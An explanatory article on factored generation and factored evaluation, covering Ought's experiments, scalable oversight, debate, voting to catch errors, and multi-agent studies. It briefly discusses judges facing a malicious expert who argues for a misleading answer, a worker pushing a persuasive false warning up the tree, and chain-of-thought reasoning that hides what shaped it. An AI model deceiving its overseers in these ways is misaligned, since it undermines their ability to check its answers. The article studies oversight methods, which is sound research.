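# Factored Generation and Factored Evaluation: Dividing the Work of Producing an Answer or of Checking It

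## Two ways to divide a hard question

Factored generation and factored evaluation are two procedures for dividing a hard question among workers who each see only a small piece of it. In factored generation, the workers produce an answer by splitting the question into easier tasks, solving those, and combining the results. In factored evaluation, they divide the work of judging an answer that someone else has proposed. Both names come from Ought, a non-profit research group that ran experiments with human participants on factored generation in 2018 and moved to factored evaluation in March 2019. Most of the interest in these procedures comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that many weak workers together could supervise a system that none of them could supervise alone.

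Some questions are too much for one worker, either because time runs out or because there is too much to read. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of the project, starts from the questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. A question about an unfamiliar branch of physics is probably not among them. If that person has 100 fast assistants, each just as capable and each with their own fifteen minutes, they can answer many more questions. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of working time. That is more than a year of full-time work, though nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. It is not obvious that 2,500 hours split this way can accomplish what one person does in 2,500 hours of continuous thought, and Ought set out to learn how far they can.

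The context limit is the cap on how much one worker may read or write, and experimenters can set it in minutes or in characters. In most of the experiments in Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), participants had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. The short time may have made the problem unnecessarily hard, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters of input and 400 of output. Its judges in 2019 could read at most 650 characters. For comparison, a film review in Ought's later experiments might run to 5,000.

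Such a limit stands in for cases where nobody could read all the material, which is why it applies even when the participant could simply read the page. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some tasks "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Even a hundred-page design document may hold more than one person can take in at once, though a person might still see how to break up a question about it. Ought also kept contexts narrow because a machine-learning system can learn to imitate people from a record of their small, explicit steps, but not from a record of someone studying a page for a week.

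The questions and subquestions form a decomposition tree. The root question, at the top, is the one the whole procedure is meant to answer. In Ought's June 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the root question is whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Its subquestions include which factors to consider and how the two options compare on them. The first of these breaks down into easier questions, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which the most recent clinical trial mentions. A worker can answer the Reddit question by reading the posts, and the result then goes back up the tree. A worker in the middle of the tree sees one question and the answers to its subquestions, and may not know the root question.

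Ought illustrates the difference between the two procedures with a trivial task. In factored generation, the participant reads "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and lists them. In factored evaluation, the participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to that question. Either participant may pass parts of the work to other people, but the root task is to produce an answer in factored generation and to compare two finished answers in factored evaluation.

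### One passage, both ways

Suppose the question is how many nouns a 60-word passage contains, not counting pronouns such as "nobody". Suppose also that no worker may read more than fifteen words or numbers, excluding the question itself. In factored generation, six workers each get a different ten-word part of the passage and return the number of nouns in it.

| Part | What the worker receives | What the worker returns |
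|---|---|---|
| 1 | The keeper wrote in his log every evening. On Monday | 4 |
| 2 | a storm broke two windows, and until morning nobody kept | 3 |
| 3 | watch over the harbor. His daughter carried oil up the | 3 |
| 4 | stairs and lit the lamp again. A ship passed safely | 3 |
| 5 | before noon. The captain sent them a letter, some coffee | 4 |
| 6 | and a new pane of glass for one broken window. | 3 |

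A seventh worker receives the six numbers, adds them and returns 20. This worker never sees the passage, and the other six never see one another's parts or the total.

The right answer is 21. The third worker read "watch over the harbor" as a command, with "watch" as a verb. The words that would have corrected the mistake, "nobody kept", went to the second worker, who had no reason to think they mattered to anyone else. None of the workers did anything foolish. In a better tree, neighboring parts would overlap by a word or two, or the third worker could ask what comes just before "watch", but someone looking at only ten words would have to notice the need for this.

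Factored evaluation of the same question begins with two experts who have read all 60 words. One answers 21 and the other answers 20. The judge at the root sees only those two numbers and cannot choose between them, so the judge asks both experts for their counts for each part. The first gives 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and the second gives 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3. They disagree only about part 3. A second judge receives the ten words of part 3 and the two counts, and asks which word is in dispute. It is "watch". A third judge must decide whether "watch" is a noun here, and the first expert quotes "nobody kept watch over the harbor". This settles the question as long as nobody can fake a quotation. The third judge decides that "watch" is a noun, so the second judge prefers 4 to 3, and the judge at the root prefers 21 to 20 without having read any of the passage.

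The comparison is unfair because the second procedure had the help of two people who had read everything. Factored evaluation depends on such experts, and tries to make their knowledge usable by a judge who knows less and has no reason to trust them. It can also miss an error that both experts make. If both had answered 20, they would have agreed on every part, and no judge would have had any reason to look at "watch". And if the third judge had decided before asking for the quotation, the wrong expert would have won.

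Factored generation returns an answer, while factored evaluation returns a preference between answers, a score, or (in one of Ought's later experiments) a verdict that a single claim is true or false. Experiments on generation therefore measure whether the tree reaches the right answer, for instance to a reading comprehension question from the SAT, the American college admission test. Experiments on evaluation present an honest answer and a misleading one, and measure whether the judge picks the honest one. Ought wanted the judge to do this consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. I think that is the right standard for anyone who intends to rely on the method, because a judge choosing at random would be right half the time, and success against a weak expert is little evidence of success against a strong one.

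### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Answers and judgments both matter in machine learning because developers train models on them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. For a third kind of task, a person can do neither unaided, because the behavior is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. Research on this third kind is called scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

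Physicists have already met a mild form of this problem. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on problems in theoretical physics, and the graders at first marked several answers from a model called Astra as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every case. The graders could discover this because their experts were able to rework the problem. Someone asking a question like the one about eye surgery may wait years to see how the decision turns out, and cannot follow all of the experts' reasoning in the meantime.

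Several proposals for training AI systems divide work in one of these two ways, roughly using factored generation to produce answers for a model to copy, or factored evaluation to produce judgments for a model to satisfy. Amplification makes a stronger system out of a weaker one by having a person break a question into subquestions, give them to copies of a model, and assemble a reply from the copies' answers. Distillation then trains a single model to match or satisfy that larger system, so that the next round starts with better assistants. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses those scores to train a second model, which does the actual task. In debate, two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

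The first experiments used people in every role because the language models of 2018 and 2019 could not reason well enough about open-ended questions to take part. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds another reason. Much of the uncertainty is about whether human judges can tell a true argument from a convincing false one, and better models would not resolve that. The paper therefore proposes that people play the parts of the models.

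It also points out that any such method is awkward to test, because it is meant for questions with no answer key, and without one nobody can tell whether it worked. Experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, with a false answer that sounds plausible. Ought created such questions by hiding a text from the judge. In one example, the experts read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice, and the judge had to decide, without reading the article, whether the project could have worked.

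A judge who has not read an article is much better off than one who could not understand it, so success in this setup would not guarantee success with real expertise. Ought planned to widen the gap between experts and judge in stages, giving the experts whole books, then all of Google, and eventually recruiting experts whose concepts the judge could not learn in the time available. Models can now fill these roles too, though people still take part in the experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both human participants and weaker language models to judge debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

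### What "factored cognition" means

Ought's vocabulary changed along with its experiments. In 2018 the group used "factored cognition" for what it later called factored generation, so when it wrote that December that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", it was referring to producing answers in pieces. Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because it expected answers to be easier to check than to produce. People often confuse this with the claim that checking is easier to divide. For some months after the switch, writers outside Ought contrasted factored evaluation with factored cognition, as if one had replaced the other.

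By October 2019, Ought was calling factored evaluation "another instance of factored cognition". The older term now covered both procedures and meant doing complex thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought kept this broad sense when it turned to language models. The 2022 tutorial *Factored Cognition* applies the term to programs that specify how to break a task into steps, and contrasts systems built from such steps with end-to-end models, which developers train only on final results. In texts from before October 2019, "factored cognition" without explanation usually means factored generation.

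## Producing an answer in pieces

In 2019 Ought began collecting estimation questions, including how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a very small frog. In factored generation, the worker who receives this question first decides whether to answer it directly or split it into smaller questions. Hardly anyone knows the number, so the worker asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells. Each question goes to another worker, who faces the same choice. The worker asked about the cell might look up a typical figure and return it. The worker asked about the frog might split the question again, asking for the frog's length and for a simple shape that resembles its body. The questions form a tree, and the ones that workers answer without splitting are its leaves. Once both volumes have come back, the first worker divides the frog's volume by the cell's.

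Suppose one worker returns cubic millimeters and the other returns cubic micrometers, and the worker at the top divides one volume by the other without noticing. The result is wrong by a factor of a billion, although both volumes are right. A better split would have asked for the same unit in both subquestions. A subquestion has to contain everything its recipient needs, and whoever writes it has to foresee those needs. Much of the disagreement about factored generation is over whether people or models can do so for problems that nobody has split up before.

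### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task has n steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then p^n. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy, that is 0.99^100, or only about 37%. At the same accuracy, the chance for the group of 10,101 people in Ought's example is practically zero.

Many tasks tolerate errors better. If the estimate of the frog's volume is off by 10%, so is the estimate of its number of cells, which is still close enough. But one wrong step can invalidate a proof or break a long program, so for those tasks the group needs some way to catch mistakes.

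The simplest way is to give each step to several workers and let them vote. With three workers who are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 97%. This takes three times as much work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by asking for answers to a step only until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

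The reason this works is simplest when there is only one possible wrong answer. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, the new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. This holds for every such sequence, so the vote picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99% accuracy, requiring one more vote of lead makes a mistake about 99 times rarer. The table shows the chance that every step comes out right.

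| Lead required | 100 steps | 10,101 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | about 0 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes a little over four answers per step on average, because the workers usually agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of answers for a task with s steps grows roughly as s times log s.

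Voting depends on the workers making different mistakes. Three workers who each received the ten words beginning "watch over the harbor" might all have taken "watch" for a verb, and would then have outvoted anyone who guessed correctly. Suppose workers are wrong on 1% of steps, and on half of those everybody makes the same mistake. Even unlimited voting leaves an error rate of 0.5%, so the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is at most 61%. If workers are wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy further. When each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

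Voting also requires answers that someone can compare. This is easy when workers count nouns, because all correct counts are the same, but two workers who split a question well may return quite different subquestions.

### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought ran experiments on factored generation with a web app called Mosaic. A participant saw one workspace at a time, containing a question and any subquestions and answers it already had. Each workspace came with a time budget, which the participant could use or pass on to a subquestion. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so it built an automatic scheduler instead. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace and made sure that subquestions were finished before the questions above them.

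Seven one-hour sessions took place over two months, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. The participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. Six of the sessions used questions from the reading comprehension part of the SAT. All but the last session generally used the 90-second limit.

One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, with several people working at once. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought predicted that they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and that prediction may well be right.

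Some of the time was lost because participants hadn't settled on common habits, such as whether to use all of the time in a workspace or return what was left when there seemed to be no good use for it. They collected proposals for such rules in a shared document, but still weren't following them consistently by the end of the year. Ought concluded that it needed stable teams who could get better at dividing questions together.

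It also introduced oracles, participants with unlimited time and all the background information who answer certain subquestions directly. An oracle takes the subquestions that people could clearly answer by splitting them further, because watching them do so would teach the experimenters very little. The other participants work on the parts of the tree where decomposition might fail. This makes an experiment much shorter, but a correct answer at the root then shows that the group could have succeeded provided that the parts the oracle filled in are as easy to divide as the experimenters believed. The same concern about the size of trees was one reason Ought later turned to evaluation.

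Ought was reluctant to give even its noncommittal verdict of December 2018. It regarded the sessions as practice in running experiments. It was confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably, but thought these questions probably hadn't involved the central difficulty of the problem.

#### Relay

In the other experiment, Relay, participants worked one after another on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematics and programming. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and then left the work to the next person. They did not have to split the puzzle into a tree of subquestions. Ought imposed only the time limit, to see which strategies people would invent.

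Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four.

This seems like a bad result for factored generation, but it is hard to say how bad. The programmers spent 47 hours on 40 puzzles, or about 70 minutes per puzzle, and one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the puzzles had five or more attempts. Many chains therefore stopped before they had used as much time as one competent person might need, and a chain also needs extra time for reading other people's notes.

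Participants also differed in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles alone with any amount of time. Without a comparison group of the same people working undisturbed, we can't tell whether a chain failed because of the ten-minute limit or because the puzzle was too hard for its members. Most players were new to the game. Doing well at it requires giving up some of your own progress to leave things in better order for the next person, which usually took people several attempts to learn. The experiment shows that strangers without practice do poorly at Relay, but it is little evidence of what a trained team could do.

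The individual chains are more informative than the total. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed all ten minutes to read it. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, an error in one line of code remained to the end because nobody had time to understand the whole program and find it. Players did better when someone had left them a task that made sense by itself. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

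### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the outcome was predictable from ordinary working life. Companies often try to divide intellectual work, and in his experience they are bad at it, even though most of their employees are trying to help. Good coordination is scarce, and so are people who can define the boundary between two jobs so that neither side needs to know much about the other. A tree of workers who each see one small question looks to him like a very large bureaucracy. A participant in Relay told him that the notes were mostly useless and that progress rarely accumulated, until someone ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in one turn.

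One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. Together they have all the relevant knowledge, but he still expects a worse contract from them than from one business owner who is also an expert in contract law. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he sees no good general solution.

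Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But using factored generation for AI alignment requires dividing nearly every problem that comes up, including all of the subproblems, and a single one that is hard to divide can spoil the result. He wrote the criticism as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered views were kinder.

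Several researchers replied that a tree of AI systems would differ from an office in important ways. Copies of one model have no careers to protect and no rival departments. Economists usually explain the inefficiencies of firms by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and many of those explanations would not apply to copies. Good working practices would also be easier to establish, because a developer can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will have it, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Before the first game of Relay, one of the researchers had predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for a particular puzzle, but would have been more optimistic about thirty.

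Wentworth answered that the startups he had worked at, with about 20 people each, had plenty of coordination problems even though almost everyone wanted the same thing. People often don't know what their work costs or is worth to someone else, even when they would gladly share the information. He also worried about which messages travel up a large tree. A worker far down might ignore the assigned question and return an urgent warning for the person at the top. If the warning is persuasive enough, everyone passes it on, whether or not it is true.

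An engineer described a difficulty that seems to me more central. Ten people can design a device that none of them could design alone, but they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. They need this overlap because sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both will see it. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not manage to design the device.

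The disagreement is largely about whether groups fail because their members want different things or because no one has enough of the relevant information. Using copies of one model could fix the first problem but not the second. Relay cannot settle this, for the reasons above, and it supports less confidence than Wentworth drew from it. Experiments with language models are a better test in one respect, because all of the workers can be copies, so conflicting goals would not explain any failures that remain.

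### Early results with language models

In 2019, Ought built a system around OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to answer questions from the Complex Web Questions dataset, such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. The system split each question, sent the parts to Google, and assembled an answer from the results. It was right about 30% of the time. On the estimation questions, GPT-2 had to learn how to divide a problem from human examples, and its steps matched the human ones in 15% of cases. Ought considered both results weak evidence that training general language models to split questions might be promising.

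In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize entire books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People could judge each small summary without reading the book. Only about one in twenty of the final book summaries was as good as a typical human one, and many read like a list of events. Someone who summarizes a passage without seeing the rest of the book can't tell whether it will matter 200 pages later.

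Researchers at Anthropic found a different trade-off in 2023 when they compared chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in one continuous text, with a factored procedure that answered each subquestion in a fresh context. The factored answers were less accurate but more faithful, meaning that the written steps better reflected how the model reached its answer. A hint in the original question can distort a chain of thought without appearing in it. This is less likely when the model answers subquestions without seeing the hint.

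### Tasks with a known division

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, distinguish divisions of a task that people fix in advance from those that a language model chooses when it sees the question. A fixed division suits work with an established routine, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software. The model doesn't have to plan, and developers can add checks for errors they know it tends to make. But a fixed division cannot adapt to an unusual question. A model that chooses its own division can adapt, though it may leave out a necessary step or add a useless one.

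The most impressive result with a fixed division comes from Meyerson and colleagues. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

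Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position for the next call to use. An answer had to get three votes ahead to win. The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. Discarding them did more to reduce mistakes that several calls had in common than to lower the average error rate. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

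Without voting, an error rate of one in a thousand, about what GPT-4.1 mini achieved with its shorter answers, would lead to over a thousand mistakes on average. If voting requires a lead of three, the formula above gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without a mistake.

It also matters that each call handled a single move. If a call makes m moves, two calls agree only when all m moves match. Agreement becomes rare as m grows, and the expected computation for the whole task rises exponentially with m. Voting takes less computation when the pieces are small, which is a reason to divide a task finely even when a model could attempt larger parts of it.

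The puzzle is almost ideal for dividing into steps, however. A few lines of code can solve it, every step has one correct answer, and the next worker can get everything it needs from the position of the disks. The prompt also supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they test only execution and not insight, by which they mean discovering a strategy. Their million correct steps are strong evidence that errors need not accumulate in a long task, but they don't show that a model can work out what the steps should be.

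Results were similar on a task that requires more reading. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 588 test problems about investors and stock prices for *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. The model receives tables of several companies' stock prices over 30 days and a list of each investor's purchases and sales. It has to find the dates on which each investor could reach a certain profit or loss, then decide who reached it first or last. The baseline was a majority vote over five answers from a single model. GPT-5 solved 57.0% of the problems this way.

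The researchers then designed a division by hand. One call works out the structure of the problem, another finds the relevant prices for one investor, and a third does that investor's calculations. A conventional program runs these calls and compares the results at the end. GPT-5's score rose to 96.5%, at a cost only about a sixth higher. Some of the 39.5-point gain may come from letting ordinary code do the coordination and the final comparison. But the division probably helped too, because each investor's case is separate and a call that is given only a few prices doesn't have to process the long tables. Dividing a task can't help much if the model fails at the small pieces. The older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it still made too many mistakes in finding prices and calculating with them.

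#### Short questions and strong models

Giving a model a correct division of a question does not always help it answer. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that need several steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. For every question, the researchers had a correct list of subquestions, which they checked by hand. A model either answered the original question directly, received the whole list and answered everything in one response, or answered one subquestion per call. The last method is very close to factored generation because the model never saw the original question.

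Smaller models usually benefited from answering the subquestions separately. Qwen 72B went from 31.7% to 61.0% on one dataset. The three strongest models, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, did worse this way than when they answered directly in 16 of 18 comparisons. GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 percentage points on MuSiQue, one of the harder datasets.

Madhwal and colleagues suspect that strong models have already learned to take these steps internally. The questions are also short, so dividing them does not spare a model from reading a long text. A model that sees the entire question also has information that a model with one subquestion lacks. For example, a later clause may show which of two people named John Smith an early step refers to.

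On longer tasks, strong models can still gain a great deal from dividing the work among agents. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports an experiment on AndroidWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates apps on a phone. Replacing several specialized agents with a single one, while leaving nearly everything else in place, cut the success rate by 26.1 points, to 53.3%. Removing any other single component made no significant difference. The experiment used one frontier model and 90 tasks.

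#### Training the pieces separately

These comparisons all use already-trained models. A very small experiment in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compares the two approaches during training. The task is to compute a·b + c·d and keep the last digit. In one setup, a single neural network was trained on the entire calculation with 160 examples. In the other, one network was trained to multiply and another to add, with 160 examples between them. Over ten runs with the better training settings, the pair learned the task every time and the single network never did.

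The single network could learn it too, given enough examples. The specialists needed fewer because each had to deal with combinations of two numbers instead of four. In some of the runs with weaker settings, the adding network had mostly memorized the sums it saw in training, and the pair did much worse on new ones. Networks this small, with about 12,000 parameters, are weak evidence about large language models. But the experiment shows how a known division of the task can reduce the training data needed, provided each specialist learns its part rather than memorizing examples.

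### The price of passing work on

Systems with several agents often use more computation than the single model they are compared with. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving both the same number of thinking tokens, the words and parts of words a model produces while it reasons. They tested four models on two sets of factual questions. In the main comparison, the multi-agent system used a planner to split the question into steps, a series of workers that shared the thinking tokens, and a final call to assemble the answer.

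With a budget of 100 tokens, which is hardly enough for any reasoning, the divided system averaged 36.4% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for the single model. At 500 tokens, the single model was slightly ahead, with 39.0% against 37.6%. Tran and Kiela conclude that at every budget above the smallest, a single model was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single model's context, and M the messages that workers pass on. The messages depend only on C, so they cannot contain more information about Y than C does: I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Anyone with the full text could write the same messages and answer from them, so having the full text can never be a disadvantage.

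The argument assumes that the single model uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that real models often don't, and in those cases the inequality doesn't show which system will do better.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate when a series of agents does better than a single agent. Their example is checking a ledger, one transaction per step. A single agent becomes less reliable as it accumulates text. In a series, each new agent starts from a summary of the earlier work, but the summary may lose something. Let λ be the increase in the error rate per token of context, k the number of tokens each step adds, s the length of a summary and h the loss from one handoff. Errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, so that they add up over the steps. After L steps, the single agent's extra errors are roughly λkL²/2, while handing over after every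 step adds roughly (h + λs)L. The two are equal at L = 2(h + λs)/(λk), and the series does better on longer tasks.

In Anchan and Sen's illustrative example, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, its failure rate rises to 19% by the hundredth transaction, and each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. With these numbers, using a new agent for every step starts to beat using a single agent at 22 steps. For a ledger with 100 transactions, a single agent succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts, a hundred agents with one step each succeed about 5% of the time, and twenty agents with five steps each succeed about 16% of the time. The one-step agents do worse than the five-step agents because every handoff loses something. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next worker receives the complete position of the disks, so the loss is close to zero and one move per worker works well.

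Anchan and Sen tested the model on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open language model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much was lost in a handoff, and predicted that teams of five-step agents would win on ledgers longer than 10 transactions. The teams did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so nobody has observed the point at which teams start to win. Still, this kind of result is more useful than another average over benchmarks, because it explains how Tran and Kiela, who used short factual questions, and Jwalapuram and colleagues, who used long price tables, can both be right even though their findings seem to contradict each other.

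Besides length, how sequential a task is may affect whether dividing it helps. *MiroFlow* (2026) describes a system for research tasks in which several agents generally did better than one, except on a benchmark called GAIA. The paper suggests this is because GAIA's tasks are strongly sequential. In one case, an agent drew a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image and passed only that conclusion to the next agent, which accepted it. A single agent would still have had the image in its context and could have gone back and corrected the mistake.

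### When finding the division is the hard part

Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried six frameworks that design a division automatically, either for each question or by searching beforehand for one that works well. On the investor problems, the frameworks did not find the good division that people had designed. Their largest gain for GPT-5 was 6.0 points, compared with 39.5 for the human-designed division. Their largest gain for any model was 6.6 points, at five times the cost of the baseline.

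Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the systems and found that many hardly divided the work. Half of the 14 final designs from one framework ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, agents with different roles agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases when GPT-5 played every role. Replacing the specialists with identical assistants made the results slightly better, if anything. These systems mostly repeated work, which helps against random errors but still gives every worker the same long tables.

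This doesn't show that language models can't divide problems. The frameworks restricted what the models could propose, and some rewarded low cost so strongly that a single call became the safest choice. The models were also no newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the gap between 6.0 and 39.5 points suggests that a system may succeed with a division people supplied even if it couldn't have found that division itself. The models in the study by Madhwal and colleagues were given the subquestions along with the question, and the strategy for the million moves was supplied in the same way.

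Meyerson and colleagues describe a first attempt to have their system divide tasks itself. Some agents propose ways to break a task into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the results. Other agents vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising. However, schools teach a standard way to split up multiplication, and the product is easy to check. There is no standard way to split a question such as which medical research a foundation should fund. Two sensible workers could propose entirely different subquestions, and a majority vote for one proposal might only mean that it was more familiar.

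## Why checking was expected to be easier to divide

When nobody knows a good way to split a question, an expert can answer it whole, and only the checking is split. In October 2019, Ought gave four reasons for having switched to this approach in March. First, capable experts already exist, so there is little point in rebuilding their abilities out of small steps. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Third, trees that produce answers grow too large. Fourth, factored generation gives a machine-learning system examples to imitate but no measure of how good an answer is, which matters for training.

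None of these is quite the claim that a judgment is easier to split into small pieces than an answer is. The first three could still make that claim more likely, though some of them support it much less than they first appear to.

### Using experts as they are

The experts Ought had in mind included machine-learning systems trained end to end. If such a system already gives good advice about eye surgery, a tree of workers with fifteen minutes each would have to rediscover what the system learned in training, and would probably do it worse. This fits the later tests by Madhwal and colleagues, in which the strongest models usually lost accuracy when they answered a short question one subquestion at a time, even though the subquestions were correct.

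Taking answers from an expert also avoids part of Wentworth's objection, because people have to divide only the work of judging the answers, not the work of producing them.

Ought attached a demanding condition to this reason. It wanted to use end-to-end models "as long as we can evaluate the quality of their outputs". A tree that produces an answer leaves a record of small steps, which anyone who doubts the answer can read. An end-to-end model leaves no such record, so nearly all the trust in its answer has to come from the check. That makes divided checking more desirable but gives little reason to expect it to work.

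### Tree size

Suppose every worker splits a question into five, and the tree has four levels below the root. The full tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, that is about 19.5 hours of work. A single path from the root to a leaf has five workspaces and takes seven and a half minutes. Adding one more level increases the full tree to 3,906 workspaces and the path to six. In general, a tree with b subquestions per question and d levels below the root has (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) workspaces, while a path has d + 1.

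Fewer workers also make fewer mistakes. If each worker is correct 99% of the time, five workers are all correct about 95% of the time, while 781 workers are all correct about once in 2,600 attempts.

But following one path is enough only if someone knows which path to follow. Suppose one of the 625 leaves contains the only error. A path chosen at random has a 1 in 625 chance of ending there, while an opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judges to it. The experts also need to know the answers in the rest of the tree, or be able to work them out. This moves most of the work from the workers to the experts, which saves effort only if the experts find it easy.

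Ought arrived at this arrangement while trying to make its generation experiments smaller. In a full experiment on the question about the number of cells in a small frog, participants have to find the volumes of the frog and of a cell through further subquestions. If an oracle supplies both volumes instead, the whole experiment fits in one workspace.

This tests only the top of the tree, so the experimenters have to open some of the subquestions and let ordinary participants answer them. They might open the wrong ones and miss the part that cannot be split. It is safer to leave the choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a question that the participants cannot answer from its subquestions. Suppose the adversary picks the question about the frog's volume. A second participant receives the oracle's answers about the frog's length and shape and has to work out the volume from them. If the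 participant succeeds, the adversary might pick the question about shape next. The adversary opens only one question at each level, and the oracle answers the others.

The experiment now has someone who knows the answers, someone who attacks them, and a series of participants with little context who follow the dispute downward. This is close to factored evaluation, which also requires the adversary to propose a rival answer and the participant to choose between the two answers without knowing who is honest. That uncertainty makes the task much harder, because participants can rely on an oracle that the experimenters have made sure is honest, but a judge cannot rely on either expert.

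Ought's first trees of judges were also large. A judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question created a task for another judge, who could ask more. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and still had no answer at the root. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one path to explore and conceded the rest. The third reason is therefore a good argument for following a single disputed path, but judging alone does not keep a tree small.

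### Sudoku and P versus NP

Ought illustrated its second reason with Sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain the digits 1 to 9. Solving one can take half an hour of trial and error. To check a finished grid, you look at 27 groups of nine digits and confirm that the printed clues are unchanged. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses the same example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He also uses a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it is working.

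Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check within a limit of that kind. For the question "Does this puzzle have a solution?", the completed grid is such a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, Sudoku on grids of any size is one of them. (The ordinary puzzle has a fixed size, so the theory does not apply to it.)

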